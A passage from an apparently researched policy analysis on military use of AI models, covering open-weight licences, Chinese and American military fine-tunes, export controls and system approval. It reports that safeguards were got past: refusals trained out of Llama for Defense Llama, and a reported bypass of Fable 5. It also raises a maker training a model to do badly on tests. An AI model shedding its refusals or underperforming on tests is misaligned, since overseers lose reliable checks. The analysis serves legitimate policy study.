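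The rulings also leave open whether a developer can build a limit into the product. Anthropic's two limits were written terms, and the majority still found that enforcing them could manipulate the product. Refusal training changes the product itself. If "manipulate" covers skilful arrangement or control, even without a bad motive, it could describe all alignment training, since every developer shapes its models according to its own judgments. It could even cover EdgeRunner 20B, a military model that was built for soldiers but refused nearly all of the veterans' hardest questions. Presumably no court would call that model sabotage, but the majority's definition makes it harder to explain why not.

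For M, the differences might look like this. The answers apply the two readings to facts that no court has considered.

| What M's maker does | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that nobody has tested M for ranking targets | Probably no risk, as the army can still use M for it | No risk |
| Forbids ranking targets in the contract | Possibly a risk | No risk, because the term is open |
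| Trains M to refuse, and tells the army | Possibly a risk | Probably no risk |
| Secretly trains M to rank targets badly | Risk | Risk |

Only the last row gets a clear answer from both sides. It is also the only row in which the maker deceives its customer.

The warning and the prohibition in the first two rows can contain the same information, that M isn't fit for this task, and differ only in whether the army may ignore it. After the ruling in Washington, a cautious American supplier has a reason to write warnings instead of prohibitions. The EU's AI Act gives suppliers a reason to do the opposite, because a provider that clearly rules out high-risk uses can avoid some duties to a customer who ignores the exclusion. A company that sells M in both places could therefore get conflicting legal advice about whether to put a prohibition in its contract.

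Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, also remains untested because he chose the designation instead. A court that allowed him to use the Act would have to decide how much the government could compel. Removing two sentences from Anthropic's contract would be easy, but it would not change Claude's reliability. To get a version that Anthropic had trained and tested for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to order the company to design one.

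## What is left of intent once a model's weights are public?

After the Pentagon installed Claude, Anthropic could no longer see or change it, but the company still knew its customer and could refuse to supply the next version. A developer that publishes its weights usually doesn't know who has the model, and it can't withhold the next version from one army without withholding it from everyone.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that once someone has downloaded a model from Llama, the company's open-weight family, Meta can't see what goes in or comes out unless the user sends it. Whoever runs the model decides where it runs and who may use it. The model keeps the refusals Meta trained into it, but anyone with the weights can try to train those refusals away.

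Once a model's weights are public, the licence is what remains of the developer's intent. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the company's use policy part of the contract, and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On paper, this is far stricter than the terms the big American developers have signed with the Pentagon.

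### Meta's exception for friendly governments

On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama after all. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and the data company Scale AI. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was tuning it to plan operations and find adversaries' weak points. Lockheed Martin added Llama to an on-premises document tool that more than 40,000 of its employees already used. Meta also made its models available to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Mobile World Live.

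Clegg argued that the world will settle on some open standard for AI whether or not the United States takes part, so the standard should be American. He placed the responsibility for using the models lawfully on the countries that deploy them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a later model, still forbids military use. Agencies whose plans are prohibited can write to the company, which considers requests case by case. Although the published rule is about the activity, how Meta applies it depends on who is asking.

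Scale AI unveiled its model Defense Llama on the day of the announcement. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that the company had spent the previous year adapting it from Llama 3. Meta's published terms banned military work throughout that time, but Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the project as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta had presumably agreed to the work.

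Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal work, said that ordinary models kept refusing questions about war planning, even from approved users on classified networks. An officer in an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution." Scale AI built Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy, then training it to answer in the style of American intelligence reports. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened building while sparing a civilian site nearby. Defense Llama discussed the target's hardness, the distance and the time available, while an unnamed commercial model declined to answer.

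Scale AI calls the model "purpose-built" and offers it for command systems and decision support. Its product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, lists target analysis as a use. Scale AI's design intent is plain, but an official who read only Meta's records for Llama 3 would find a general model with a ban on military use.

### ChatBIT

Three days before Meta's announcement, a Reuters investigation described a Chinese model built in much the same way. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that six researchers published a paper in June about ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built ChatBIT from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Reuters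 calls this model Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

Meta called any use by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that ChatBIT was significant, because its makers had added only 100,000 military dialogues while other models learn from trillions of tokens. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the trillions of tokens go into pre-training, which Meta had already paid for. One would expect a small data set from people adapting somebody else's model, and Korea's SALUTE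 used only 255,000 defence questions in its first round of fine-tuning. A better reason for doubt is that nobody outside the project has tested ChatBIT.

Other Chinese papers described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for aircraft and Llama to process police intelligence. The security-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's arms industry had adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

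ChatBIT and Defense Llama were both built from Llama, trained further on military examples, and intended for intelligence and planning. A rule based on the activity would treat them alike. Meta supported Defense Llama and condemned ChatBIT because of who made them. That is a defensible position for an American company, but it has little to do with what Llama was designed for.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military purchasing

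Chinese forces now have good open models made in China. In October 2025 Reuters reported a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months calling for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of what the PLA buys.

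Some claims about results look inflated. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. At that rate, the planners would finish a scenario about every 17 seconds. Reuters couldn't verify the claim.

Cheung and Lau also found doubters inside the PLA. Experts at its artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and warned that the lighter V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried that open software would expose the army to manipulation and data leaks.

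In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a longer set of records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used it. Their Republican chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models in America, so they had a motive to look for military links, but the evidence is the PLA's own purchase notices. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from a Georgetown University group, also found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

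ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the PLA also wanted commercial AI to write medical records and support doctors' decisions, and had explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks. So one army is seeking something like M's first sale and something close to its third.

Keeping weights private is not a complete defence. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) found from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that researchers had trained domestic military systems on the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they could do without the weights.

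### gpt-oss and the allies

The American military wants open models because they can run offline. As Tadross pointed out in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a unit under electronic attack can't radio home for an answer. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models that can run this way, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. According to a WIRED article that November, summarised in CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), the military and its contractors were strongly interested in running them offline. EdgeRunner had already built its military model on gpt-oss-20b.

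This weakens OpenAI's cloud-only safeguard against autonomous weapons. The safeguard holds for the models under OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but a drone maker could install gpt-oss without asking the company. That model is much weaker, though perhaps good enough for some jobs.

Little is publicly documented elsewhere. With SALUTE, the defence industry of South Korea, an American ally, is building on Alibaba's Qwen. The French company Mistral publishes some of its weights and has contracts with the French and Luxembourg forces, but it isn't clear whether they run the open models or the commercial ones. There seems to be no well-documented public case of Ukrainian forces using a named open-weight language model. Meta's policy withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from any company based in the EU, whether or not it makes arms.

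| Case | Date | Base model | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, China | June 2024 | Llama, 13 billion weights | A research paper; no confirmed service |
| Defense Llama, US | November 2024 | Llama 3 | A live demonstration; the vendor reports some military users |
| P60 combat-support vehicle, China | February 2025 | DeepSeek, version not given | A public unveiling by its maker, Norinco |
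| EdgeRunner 20B, US | 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | The vendor's own tests |
| SALUTE, South Korea | 2026 | Qwen3-8B-Base | A research paper |
| PLA cyber range, China | July 2026 | DeepSeek, version not given | A purchase notice |

### What the licences allow

Most of the models in that table came with no limit on military use. OpenAI released gpt-oss and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone, including an army, use, change and sell the model, on conditions that mostly concern keeping the copyright notices, and both disclaim any warranty.

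Llama's licence, by contrast, limits how the model can be used, which puts it outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source (Fortune, 2024). Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) work in a similar way. They allow free use and copying except for a list of forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. They forbid military use only if the licence's author put it on the list.

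The wording of Llama's ban is less clear than it looks. It comes under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether an army hospital may use Llama to summarise its patients' notes. Under the same heading, the policy bans operating critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. In Meta's example, an electricity company may not use Llama to run a city's grid. The Llama 4 version also bans removing safety measures, so a company that trained away the model's refusals, as Scale AI did with Llama 3, would need Meta's permission for that too.

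Meta has since moved to a permissive licence. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, along with an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for one version, lists an Apache 2.0 licence and contains no ban on military use. The page prohibits illegal uses, including breaches of trade law. It also refers readers to a usage policy, but has only the word "link" in brackets where the address should be.

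### Who could enforce a ban against an army?

The Apache and MIT licenses contain no ban on military use. Under Llama's license, only Meta could sue over a violation, and it would first have to learn of it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* noted that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. That count also covers hosted models, where the developer can at least see the traffic.

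If Meta found out that the Pentagon was using its model in a way the license didn't allow, American law would let Meta claim money for the use of copyrighted work, but a court wouldn't order the military to stop. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, because an algorithm produces them.

Enforcing a licence against a foreign army is harder. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally shields foreign states from suits in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. Courts must classify an activity by its nature, not its purpose, and the Supreme Court reasoned in 1992 that even a contract to buy army boots is commercial. Meta could therefore argue that the PLA engaged in commercial activity when it took a software licence, whatever the software was for. It would still have to show a close enough connection to the United States. Even if it won,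 it could not seize the PLA's military property, which the Act protects. No AI developer seems to have brought such a case.

A licence does restrain companies with lawyers and something to lose. Lockheed Martin wouldn't knowingly build on a model it had no right to use, and Meta's decision to announce an exception suggests that defence contractors cared about the ban. In that case, the ban held back the American side more than the Chinese side until Meta exempted the Americans.

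### Does a release to everyone express an intent?

There is a good argument that design intent doesn't survive the publication of a model's weights. A company that sells a model to an army has chosen that customer, or at least accepted its money, but once a company posts the weights for download, a hospital and an army can take the same file on the same terms. There is also no contract, sales pitch or customer specification, which are the usual evidence of intent. American export law mostly doesn't restrict published weights anyway.

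Even after a model's weights are public, somebody has decided what to train into them and written about it. The Muse Glimmer page lists intended uses such as coding, running software tools and generating training data. Meta trained the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and to respect limits on which tools it may use, and tested it for chemical and biological risks. A reader would conclude that Meta had office work and programming in mind.

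That reading is probably right, but the evidence isn't very strong. Writing a list of intended uses takes little effort. Training takes much more, but most of it is useful for both civilian and military purposes. Meta built Muse Glimmer for "autonomous agentic tasks" on a user's own device, with no network connection, and somebody designing a drone for a battlefield where signals are jammed would want the same capability. The page doesn't suggest that Meta had drones in mind, but nothing in the model would prevent its use in one.

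Support after release is better evidence of intent, because it has a known recipient. Meta's part in Defense Llama shows what it was willing to see Llama do better than the policy that banned such uses. It also matters whether Chinese developers have supported military or intelligence users. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but gave no details in that reply, and DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and didn't know what anyone had discussed.

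If DeepSeek's engineers did help the PLA, the company would share responsibility for that project, but that wouldn't mean they had designed R1 for war. Such help shows what a developer intends for one customer at one time, and R1's weights were public before the help began.

### M as a free download

Suppose M's maker had posted the weights and never made its three sales. The hospital and the army each download a copy.

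| The developer could | Hospital notes | Supply convoys | Target ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Only by licence, which a hospital would probably obey | Only by licence, which a contractor might obey | Only by licence, which a hostile army would ignore |
| Notice it | Perhaps, if the licence requires public credit | If the army publishes a tender or paper | If the army publishes a tender or paper |
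| Answer for it | Its EU duties as a model provider remain | Probably not, unless it helped | Probably not, unless it helped |

The developer has the most control over civilian uses, which worry people least. Llama's licence requires anyone who distributes a product built on the model to display "Built with Llama", so a company that sold note-taking software to a hospital would be easy to find. An army's private copy carries no such label. Meta could learn about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and the Reuters report came about five months later. If they had not published, they would have run little risk of being found out.

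Publishing M's weights changes less than one might expect for an army that M's maker would have sold to anyway. Compared with Anthropic, M's maker gives up only the ability to end a contract and to withhold the next version. An army that finds the published version too old can switch to another developer's open model or improve its own copy. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Alibaba, Qwen's developer, can hardly track what people do with them all.

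The developer would bear more responsibility if, besides publishing M, it had its engineers connect the model to a foreign army's weapons, because American law would still require a licence for that work. In the EU, releasing M under an open licence would leave the developer with some duties but much less paperwork.

M's maker makes its one technical decision before release. It could train M to refuse to rank targets, though a determined army could undo that training, or it could withhold the weights. Meta tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology, found it about level with other models of its size, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred the hacking and loss-of-control risks from the rating of a stronger model. The page on Muse Glimmer mentions no test of target ranking. M's maker could run such a test, but if M did well, the only sure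 way to stop a hostile army from running it on its own servers would be to withhold the weights from everyone, including the hospital.

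## Could rules on capability, end use or deployment replace rules on intent?

Whether M's maker should withhold the weights depends on how well M ranks targets, and hardly at all on what the company intended. Governments could likewise ignore intent and restrict a model based on what it can do, or on who uses it and how, or they could approve each finished system for a stated job. The United States has tried capability rules on AI models three times since 2023, and none lasted long. Customer checks have a longer record, and regulators have approved whole aircraft for decades.

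### Where a military use becomes visible

Hickey asks how easily one country could tell another's civilian AI from its military AI and finds ambiguity at four points: the inputs to a model, its capabilities, the use cases of the system around it, and its deployment.

Military and civilian AI are hardest to tell apart by their inputs. The same chips can run climate models and war plans, so Hickey rates computing power as low to medium for distinguishing the two, data as low and algorithms as very low. Capabilities become harder to classify as models become more general, because long-term planning is useful to both retailers and armies. Systems are easier to classify, with software rated medium and military hardware high, since a missile is expensive to convert to another use. Deployments are easier to tell apart when armies and civilians use specialised versions, and harder when civilian progress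 spills over into military capability.

Hickey's best example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported the United States putting it in the Black Sea, because it would have done little against Russian missiles. Its narrow range of uses was evidence that the Americans were worried about Iran. M has no such limits, so an army that installs it can't reassure its neighbours this way.

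These ratings are one person's judgment from 2024, and they concern rival states, which see much less than an inspector with access would. But they fit M, whose training data and weights are the same in the hospital and the army. The difference appears only when somebody connects a sensor feed. Regulators therefore have little evidence if they apply a rule early, to inputs, and much better evidence if they wait and apply one to deployed systems.

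### Counting operations

President Biden's 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by dangerous capabilities, but no agreed test for those existed. In the meantime, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) had to tell the government about their training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

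A week earlier, the Biden administration had put the same number into export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the control as a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security).

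M's fine-tuning, the training step with an obvious military purpose, adds almost nothing to the compute that a threshold like this measures. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token of text. If M has 100 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. If the company then fine-tunes M on the 50,000 labelled sensor reports, at 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them takes about 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about 1/300,000 of the pre-training compute and less than a three-millionth of the threshold.

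Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think this kind of error is built into American policy. They argue that officials came to treat computing power as a measure of danger because it is easy to count, and that the systems most useful in war often need very little of it. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, around a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin, is for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

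Their other, political objection is that no official had defined the harm the controls were meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that it had become less likely before relaxing them. Commerce justified dropping the 2025 rule by citing its burden on industry and its effect on diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

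The examples are good evidence against compute as the only test, but weaker evidence against it as one test among several, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that compute is irrelevant. The threshold also misses a model trained on pictures of destroyers' radars. That model's design intent is about as clear as software's can be, so the kind of intent rule that fails for M would catch it most easily.

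### A definition that joins intent to capability

Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization without a threshold, as "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to harm bodies, computers or minds. Their definition also covers gaining an "asymmetric advantage" in a conflict and giving substantial help with either.

The definition joins intent and capability with "or", so a system that meets either test is covered. The intent test covers people who deliberately misuse a system, whatever its quality. The capability test covers a system that can, for instance, design new pathogens, regardless of what its developer meant. Intent can therefore bring a system under the definition, but benign intent can't exclude a system that meets the capability test.

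The capability has to be immediate or reachable with little modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to spot tanks doesn't count. An advantage is asymmetric only if it could plausibly change the outcome of a war, which might include better logistics but not ordinary commercial savings.

M can rank targets as sold, so it seems to be weaponized even while it summarises notes in a hospital. But Gupta and Reddie also write that the definition can exclude a large foundation model in benign use when there is no credible scenario for misuse. Officials could disagree about whether an army's purchase makes such a scenario credible for every copy of M or only for the army's copy. The convoy sale is no easier to classify, because somebody has to guess whether M's routes would change a war or just save fuel.

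Gupta and Reddie want regulators to settle such questions by testing. Each test would specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware. A military test might measure how well a system recognises targets in overhead images when its sensors are degraded. They distinguish such tests from tests of knowledge, since a model can answer questions about chemical precursors without being able to plan a synthesis. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would run the tests on a secure research cluster, and the Commerce Department would adjust its export thresholds to match the results.

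They concede that developers could train models to suit the tests, and that whoever has access to the testing facilities gains an advantage. A bigger difficulty for M is that the dangerous skill and the useful one are nearly the same. A test for nerve-agent design can single out an ability that few hospitals need, but a test for ranking reports by importance would measure the skill M uses to sort a hospital's referrals by urgency. Any strong general model would probably pass that test.

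### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that ruled out mandatory licensing. The order also planned a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two models, apparently without such a benchmark.

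Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has more safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way round those safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

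Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the rule on military-intelligence end uses, which is tied to particular countries, although the letter applied worldwide. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The action was therefore based on both a capability, finding and exploiting software flaws, and a forecast of who might use it. Anthropic had trained and equipped Fable to refuse such requests, but this design intent didn't help the company.

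Anthropic disputed the capability in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but four Members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether he had tested them all against one standard. Without such a standard, regulators can reach opposite decisions on two equally capable models, and outsiders have nothing to check those decisions against.

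The letter also broadened the meaning of "export". Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that those opinions were still on its website. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of over 100 approved American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). That phrase concerns who might get hold of the models more than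 what the models can do. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to test its future models, and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

The government stayed involved in model releases after the episode. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers.

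Rasser proposes that Congress create a security review agency with emergency powers, protection against industry capture and one process for every developer. Critics would expect industry to capture the agency anyway, but Rasser replies that the present system is worse, because in June the government acted on one company's unverified claim about another company's product. This argument is persuasive about procedure, but an agency would still need to decide which capabilities are dangerous. Rasser's case rests on hacking, where a working exploit is fairly good evidence of danger, and there is no equivalent evidence for target ranking.

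### Licensing copies that go abroad

A government could also base its rule on how foreigners get access to a model. For example, it could require a licence to install a restricted model abroad but leave foreigners free to use the same model over the internet.

If a rule restricted installing M abroad, M's maker would need a licence to put it in a foreign army's data centre, but not to answer the same army's prompts from its own servers. That rule is easy to apply and hard to dodge by relabelling, but the army can still get its ranked list from the maker's servers. Lutnick's letter did nearly the reverse, restricting foreigners' use of models that stayed on American servers.

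### Watching the customer

Rules on end use distinguish M's three sales better than any threshold does. To apply them, someone has to find out who the customer is and what the customer does, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers is well placed to do that.

The provider of a commercial service has the customer's account and payment details, every prompt and answer, and the volume of use, and it can run software over these records to look for patterns. Anthropic requires that customers' data for Fable be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards and shut them down. If an officer pasted sensor reports into M's public website every morning, M's maker could notice and close the account.

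Data retention also burdens the hospital, because the provider might keep patients' notes on its servers for a month to catch misuse by someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that its retention rule causes real problems with customers.

Classified work removes most of that view. The right-hand column below follows the arrangement for Claude Gov.

| What the provider can do | Commercial service | Classified network |
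|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Account and payment details, though a reseller may stand in between | Knows the agency or contractor, but probably not the unit |
| Read prompts and answers | Yes | No |
| Look for patterns across many requests | Yes | No, only the government can |
| Stop a use | Block the request or close the account | Withhold the next version or go to court |
| See what people do with an answer | No | No |

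OpenAI's cloud-only contract is meant to preserve some of the left-hand column on classified networks by having OpenAI run its own classifiers there. But no provider sees what happens after an answer leaves its server. A government can see all of it, so an end-use rule for its own army works like an Article 36 review, with the army checking itself.

Users are hard to identify even on the open internet. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, and nationality is a simpler fact than employment by an intelligence service. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that, under the 2025 weights rule, cloud providers were to treat it as a warning sign when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. That is sensible, but it only helps with customers who disclose a foreign parent.

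Rules on end use also depend on intention, because an end use is only a plan until it happens. An exporter who asks what a buyer will do with M is asking what the buyer intends, and catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows of that intention. End-use rules still suit general models better than rules on design intent, because M's maker had no particular use in mind, while the army that bought M to rank targets did.

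### Approving the whole system

Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately and also require approval of the aircraft they go into. Governments could treat the AI model M like an engine. General tests of M would count toward approval, but nobody could use it to rank targets until the assembled system had been tested for that job.

An approval of this kind would have to record at least:

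- the task, such as ranking up to 100 reported sites for an officer to review;
- the exact version of M and its standing instructions;
- the data feeds and tools that M can use, and those it can't;
- who acts on the list, and how long that person has;
- the test results, and which changes would cancel the approval.

The tests are straightforward but laborious. To support the earlier example claim, that M puts a hospital in its top ten less than once in a thousand lists, testers would need about 3,000 independent lists with no failures. This is because n such lists give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. If one list fails, they need about 4,700 in all. At a hundred sites each, 3,000 lists contain 300,000 site reports, and the testers must know the truth about every one. They could reuse sites in new combinations, but then the lists would no longer be independent and the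 95% figure would overstate their confidence. An army that changes its model every few months would have to repeat the tests each time.

Limits on tools are easier to check. The convoy version of M needs a map and road reports, but not a connection to the sensor feed or to a launcher. An inspector can check what the software has permission to access without establishing what anyone intended. Hickey's ratings also favour this stage, and Hickey's proposed remedies include joint military and civilian assessments of systems and clearer testing protocols for defence uses.

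Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, sketch how a military might build such a system. The commercial model is a replaceable part that only produces analysis. Software owned by the state decides which model gets which task, logs the version and the prompts, applies the state's own restrictions and sends serious cases to a person. No model output can directly trigger the use of force. The design is conceptual and not backed by experiments, and Wei and Shu withhold its inner workings as trade secrets.

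Wei and Shu want to stop suppliers from limiting armies, and their main example is the Anthropic dispute. They therefore give every control to the state, with no outside checks. The logs would be very useful to an investigator after a mistaken strike, if the army agreed to share them. Swapping models easily also conflicts somewhat with testing them properly, although Wei and Shu would let the military freeze a version and roll back to an older one.

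Better testing won't fix two weaknesses of system approval. An army can split a system up, as with the launcher and the laptop that differ only by a cable. Many soldiers also want a general assistant, which has no single task to approve. If the army approves M for "staff work", an officer can paste forty sensor reports into it, but approving M only for summarising personnel files removes most of the reason for buying a general model.

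The stated task is also an intended purpose, but the party who will use the system writes it, and the tests and tool limits make it somewhat more specific. Under the EU's AI Act, the seller usually writes the intended purpose, and the Act would not cover M's third sale anyway, because it excludes military uses.

### The rules compared

The first column uses the American export definitions. The other columns use the 10^26 threshold, a test of M's skill like the ones Gupta and Reddie propose, buyer rules like the American catch-all controls, and approval by task.

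| | Design intent | Training compute | Tested capability | End use and end user | System approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for each case? | Not always, as officials can describe M's function in two ways | Yes | Only with a published test and pass mark | Usually, if the facts are known | Yes for a narrow task, no for a general assistant |
| Can someone other than the maker check? | Yes, from development records, if they exist | Roughly, from chips and power use | Yes, with access to the model | Partly, from logs and trade records | Yes, but the army controls access |
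| Does it survive relabelling? | Mostly, as late labels don't count | Yes | Yes | No, if the buyer lies well | Mostly, unless the task is vague |
| Hospital notes | Free | Free | Restricted if M scores high | Free | Tested for accuracy |
| Supply convoys | Free | Free | Restricted if M scores high | Licence for some armies | Tested, with no link to weapons |
| Target ranking | Free if the records are good | Free | Restricted if M scores high | Licence for some armies | Tested hardest, with an officer deciding |
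| Where intent returns | It is the rule | Nowhere | When a model scores badly | In the buyer's plans | In the stated task |

Only the compute threshold leaves intent out entirely, because it ignores what anybody does with the model. A rule based on tested capability brings intent back in when a model does badly. If M ranks targets poorly, its maker might have trained it to do so during tests, or M might just be poor at the task, and a regulator who wants to know which has to ask about the maker's intentions.

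Only the two right-hand columns treat the hospital and the target-ranking officer differently, and both need a government willing to apply them to its own army or its allies. Neither restrains a hostile army that has downloaded M. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, but a limit on them would hinder an army that wanted to train its own M much more than one that wanted to run a copy, because the weights of a model that size take up only about 100 gigabytes of memory, which one or two high-end data-centre chips can hold.
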